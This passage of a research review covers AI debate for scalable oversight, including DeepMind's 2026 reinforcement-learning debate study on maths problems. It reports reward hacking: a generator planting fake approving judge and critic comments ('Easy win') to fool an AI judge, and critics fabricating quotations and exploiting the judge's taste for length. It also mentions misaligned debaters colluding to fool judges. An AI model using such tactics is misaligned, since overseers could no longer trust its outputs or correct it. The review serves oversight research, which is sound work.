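These results partly support the DeepMind team's diagnosis, because a judge that doesn't check the arguments it hears gains nothing from hearing more of them. They fit less well with the 2024 guess that a judge's own reasoning gets in the way, since the judges that benefited were the ones that checked the arguments themselves. They also suggest why Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself when it could see everything they saw. Debaters no more capable than the judge may have no better information to pass on.

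With only five pairs, though, this is at most a well-supported hypothesis. Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so we can't tell which one matters more, and the three pairs in which debate helped also had the most capable models. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The tasks have answers that a computer can check, and Elasky and his colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for research plans or essays.

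### Human judges

People don't necessarily fail in the same way as model judges. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on human experiments, describes a study that hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories the judge hadn't read. The judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But according to Kenton and colleagues, debate stopped working in that study when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The problem there was the debaters, since people had judged well when other people argued. Khan and colleagues' later success with GPT-4-Turbo and human judges suggests that stronger models narrowed the gap with human debaters, at least on stories.

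Human judges also bring their own beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using people with strong prior views and AI judges that played people with similar backgrounds and beliefs. After a debate, the people were right 70.1% of the time and the AI judges 78.5%. This gap matters for the plan to train models to stand in for human judges, because a model that judges better than the people it represents will make debate look safer than it is.

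In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped people correct their judgements, while AI judges had mixed results. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). Results from one kind of judge therefore don't reliably predict results from another.

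Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a more realistic situation, in which people know the AI's answer and that it is usually right. They recruited 192 people online and gave them hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Everyone could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them even when they were false. Like Kenton and colleagues, they found open consultancy hard to beat reliably, even when nobody had trained the consultant to persuade.

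Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit came from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer every question their supervisors can.

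DeepMind's safety team found a similar problem when it studied people checking facts in AI output. Shah and Farquhar report that giving raters evidence gathered by an AI helped a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. The study didn't test debate, since the raters had no opposing AI to challenge that reasoning. But a debate also consists largely of an AI's reasoning, and it helps only if the opponent's objections prompt enough checking to outweigh the trust that the arguments create.

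### Debate's place in DeepMind's safety plan

The team kept working on debate despite these results. Kenton co-wrote DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Shah and Farquhar still recommend as the best account of the team's overall vision. In the paper's plan, amplified oversight, which includes debate, is meant to supply accurate feedback while a model is in training. Monitoring and access controls form a second line of defence in case the trained model is misaligned anyway. By July 2026, most of the team's work on amplified oversight consisted of experiments with various forms of debate.

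The second line would be necessary even if debate worked perfectly. In their August 2024 summary, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan warned that even flawless oversight may not be enough, because it can only correct what a model does in situations that come up during training. Under distribution shift, when the model meets different situations, it may behave in ways its overseers would never have approved. For example, it might have learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. They proposed adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, along with better estimates of the model's uncertainty and monitoring after release.

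## The 2026 study: training debaters by reinforcement learning

The first attempts to train language models as debaters used QuALITY, the reading task in which the judge can't see the story. Radhakrishnan described one attempt, made at Anthropic, in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). That training did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). Arnesen and his colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on debates against itself and trained the judge so that its confidence matched how often it was right. Their judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, and none of the versions of consultancy they tried had the same effect.

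In both projects, researchers told the debaters which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. That design can show whether debate helps a judge, but not whether it teaches the AI to give better answers, which is the purpose of using debate in training. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said the field was still "quite far from what we really want".

Google DeepMind's team was working on this gap. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that its recent debate experiments were still unpublished, and linked to a talk on the approach without naming the speaker. Kenton had spoken about scalable oversight in March, at an event described in the research organisation FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). His colleague Rory Greig gave a short talk there on how debate can reduce reward hacking. The full results of the team's debate experiments came out in August.

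### Training against an AI judge

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdict is the reward. Developers can use RLAIF on tasks that have no answer key, but it is prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors and scores well without doing the task better. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether a critic that points out flaws to the judge would prevent this.

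The team used an AI judge, though in 2024 they had expected people to do this job. In a blog post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say they now expect each generation of AI to supply the reward for training the next, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, more than any person could read in time. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, half for training and half for validation. A single model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both the generator, which writes a solution, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. Each problem went through these steps:

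1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads everything except the private reasoning and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes of eight go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

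Training then updated the model in both roles but not the judge. On its own, the judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other kinds of training. The baseline had the same judge but no critic. The other had no AI judge and rewarded the generator for matching the correct answer, which gives an approximate upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve. In the debate and baseline runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

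A developer who trained a model this way would keep only the generator's first answer from each debate. The main measure of success was therefore the generator's accuracy, whereas the 2024 study had measured the judge's.

### How to detect reward hacking

The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth as training goes on. They use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

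MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong ones it rejects, *FP* the wrong ones it accepts and *FN* the correct ones it rejects.

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness is about 0.61. Later in training, the generator still gets 70 right but has learned to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 68 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions has risen from 72% to 92%, so the reward curve looks excellent, but the correlation has dropped to about 0.29. The correlation also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, which mattered in this study.

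### Higher and steadier accuracy

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on correct answers beat the baseline by 4.67 percentage points at the peak, and debate beat it by 2.11, about 45% as much.

That percentage is imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single run. If the upper limit's true accuracy were 75.9%, the bottom of the range Kenton and colleagues give, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

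Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less correlated with the truth. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the correlation held up for much longer. They could find the baseline's peak because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to write research reports would have no such answers and wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method that stays near its peak matters more than two points of peak accuracy. This argument seems right, and it means that the table understates the practical difference, because it uses the baseline's peak, which nobody could locate in real use.

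Debate took longer to reach the same point. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. They checked whether learning had settled by playing versions of each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic stopped clearly improving after about a quarter of the training and the generator after about 40%, and neither seemed to be cycling through strategies. This is some evidence that the game was stable, but the critic was not honest, and the hope in debate theory is for a stable game in which both sides are honest.

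### What the models learned to do

Without a critic, the generator learned to add remarks to its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

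In one transcript, the generator gave a wrong answer, followed it with approving comments from an invented critic and judge, and added "Easy win". The real judge accepted the answer. The problem was about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Her boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch she has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders in which she types the remaining letters after lunch. Any of letters 1 to 7 may still be on the pile. The generator assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and she types it first, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But she may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point while she works down the pile. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, so the correct total is 704.

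The generator trained with a critic did not show the same hacking, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. In another transcript it tried to minimise an expression with a value at which a cubic equation would need three positive roots. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real root at that value. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and ruled against the generator. In a third transcript the critic attacked a correct solution with a muddled objection about zeros, and the judge rejected the objection after similar checking. Kenton and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the judge reached the right verdict.

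By default, the critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely did. Critics given a second prompt, to present the strongest evidence against the solution, ended up behaving the same way. Both learned to point out real gaps and to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They earned reward only when the judge sided against the generator, and this outweighed their instructions.

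The team accepts this in principle. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the ideal critic to a "highly motivated defense attorney", although a prosecutor would be a closer match. The critic may lie, because its job is to challenge the generator's first answer as strongly as possible.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a weakened judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve problems by itself. Without a critic, the generator now hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator write a rebuttal helped more, raising accuracy nearly to that of ordinary debate under the full-strength judge.

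This is the first time a longer debate has helped in the team's experiments. In 2024, extra rounds made no significant difference for prompted debaters, and in 2026 the rebuttal gave no advantage under the full-strength judge either. The rebuttal seems to help when the judge has little ability of its own, as would also be the case for people overseeing a superhuman system.

The transcripts are less encouraging, because under the weak judge the critic fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after seeing both the critique and the rebuttal. Kenton and colleagues call the result a "tentative positive update".

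### Models told to mislead

In another test, Kenton and colleagues prompted the generator to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the words "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training it stopped following the instruction, solved the problems properly and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. The researchers think solving the problem was the easier way to win.

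The generator also recovered when it had no critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate. Debate added the same stability as before. When the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge as well, the generator's accuracy still recovered, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse.

Kenton and colleagues call this a mild stress test, since a model that follows a bad prompt is much easier to correct than one that has learned bad aims. They add in a footnote to the blog post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try their hardest to win. Models that were already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. The team wants to start debate training before a model becomes misaligned, and hopes it will prevent misalignment caused by mistakenly rewarding bad behaviour. For example, a coding agent that scores well by tampering with its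 tests may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. However, the experiments measured mathematical accuracy and did not test whether debate reduces scheming or deception.

### Tricks generalise easily

With an AI judge, the generator earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on the ones it had trained on. The gap was much larger when it trained on correct answers. An experiment with only a fifth of the training problems suggests that the gap was small with an AI judge because the generator learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues think that these weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. A trick that fools the judge once would therefore work on almost any problem, and a small number of training problems where the judge can be fooled could do widespread damage.

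### Critics that know more than they can convey

The critic's reward stopped rising early in the main runs. To find out whether the critic could improve further, Kenton and colleagues trained critics on the correct answers, using solutions from a fixed generator. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do it reasonably well, but those rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict improved only slowly.

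The model evidently could distinguish good solutions from bad ones, but it had trouble convincing the judge. The judge's signal may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may stick too firmly to its first impression. A critic that can detect a flaw but can't convince the judge of it adds nothing to the training signal. Kenton and colleagues say this difficulty limits how effective debate can be.

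Whether to train the critic at all is also disputed. In the study's preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and the researchers conclude that the two roles have to learn together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, had found little benefit from optimising the critic. Their test used only ten programming questions and no training, so it is weak evidence against a result from full reinforcement learning. But other unpublished work from the same group suggests that a fixed critic may do better than a trained one.

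### Word limits and game balance

All the favourable results depend on a limit on the length of the critic's critiques. In preliminary runs without that limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text, after which accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

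They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with each word over the limit. All three gave similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, but the generator's accuracy stayed stable.

An obvious drawback of the limit is that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit is also hard to reconcile with the argument for debate, which relies on the opponent to expose deception. Here the researchers had to restrict how much the critic said because the generator and the judge couldn't handle its critiques. The critic has a built-in advantage, since it sees the solution before it writes, while the generator has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues see some merit in a game that demands an overwhelmingly convincing solution, but they admit that the critic's behaviour doesn't inspire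 confidence.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report the same problem in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy rose in every run, and as they had hoped, accuracy with debate was between the results of training without a critic and training on correct answers. But after about 50 training steps with longer debates, the judge began rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotive language. In some debates it first agreed that the solution was correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The researchers report a single random seed and say they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the baseline.

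Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in its dataset, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model had room to improve both at solving problems and at criticising solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's parameters.

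This may explain why debate did more for accuracy in their study, but it doesn't explain the critic's behaviour well. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for attacking and give it the last word. The main debate format in the DeepMind study had both features, and its critics also overwhelmed the judge when they could write at length. A tight word limit and a stronger judge probably account for much of the difference. At the London workshop in March, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that debate can also backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), trained models on the prover-estimator game and found misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

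Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic when the generator can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such fixes would make the game robust or just move the problem elsewhere.

### What mathematics can't show

Mathematics suits this research because anyone can check the final answer. The tasks that most need oversight have no such check, and Kenton and colleagues say that without an objective answer, a persuasive or flattering argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one. A critic can show that a cubic equation lacks the roots a solution needs, but it is much less clear what would settle a dispute over whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair.

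The researchers also relied on the correct answers to check that their training was working. Without them, they could still easily notice a critic that won almost every debate, but they could mistake one that won somewhat too often, by making the judge a little too harsh, for a good critic. On an open-ended task, nobody could confirm that a 100-word limit had balanced the game, or that a limit tuned on mathematics still worked.

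Mathematics may make debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Finding the flaw was therefore not always enough, and the judge might have to solve the whole problem itself. In theory, a judge can settle a dispute by checking one small step, but the judge had little chance to do so in this experiment. A task that rewarded sound reasoning would be a fairer test, but the researchers would then need another way to establish the truth.

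For open-ended tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of the training, to stand in for the correct answers. That would extend the measurements to essays and research plans, but it assumes that the stronger judge doesn't fall for the same tricks as the weaker one. This is uncertain when the two judges come from the same model family and learned from similar data. They raise a related doubt about the study itself, because its judge and debaters have similar designs and training, while people overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in quite different ways.
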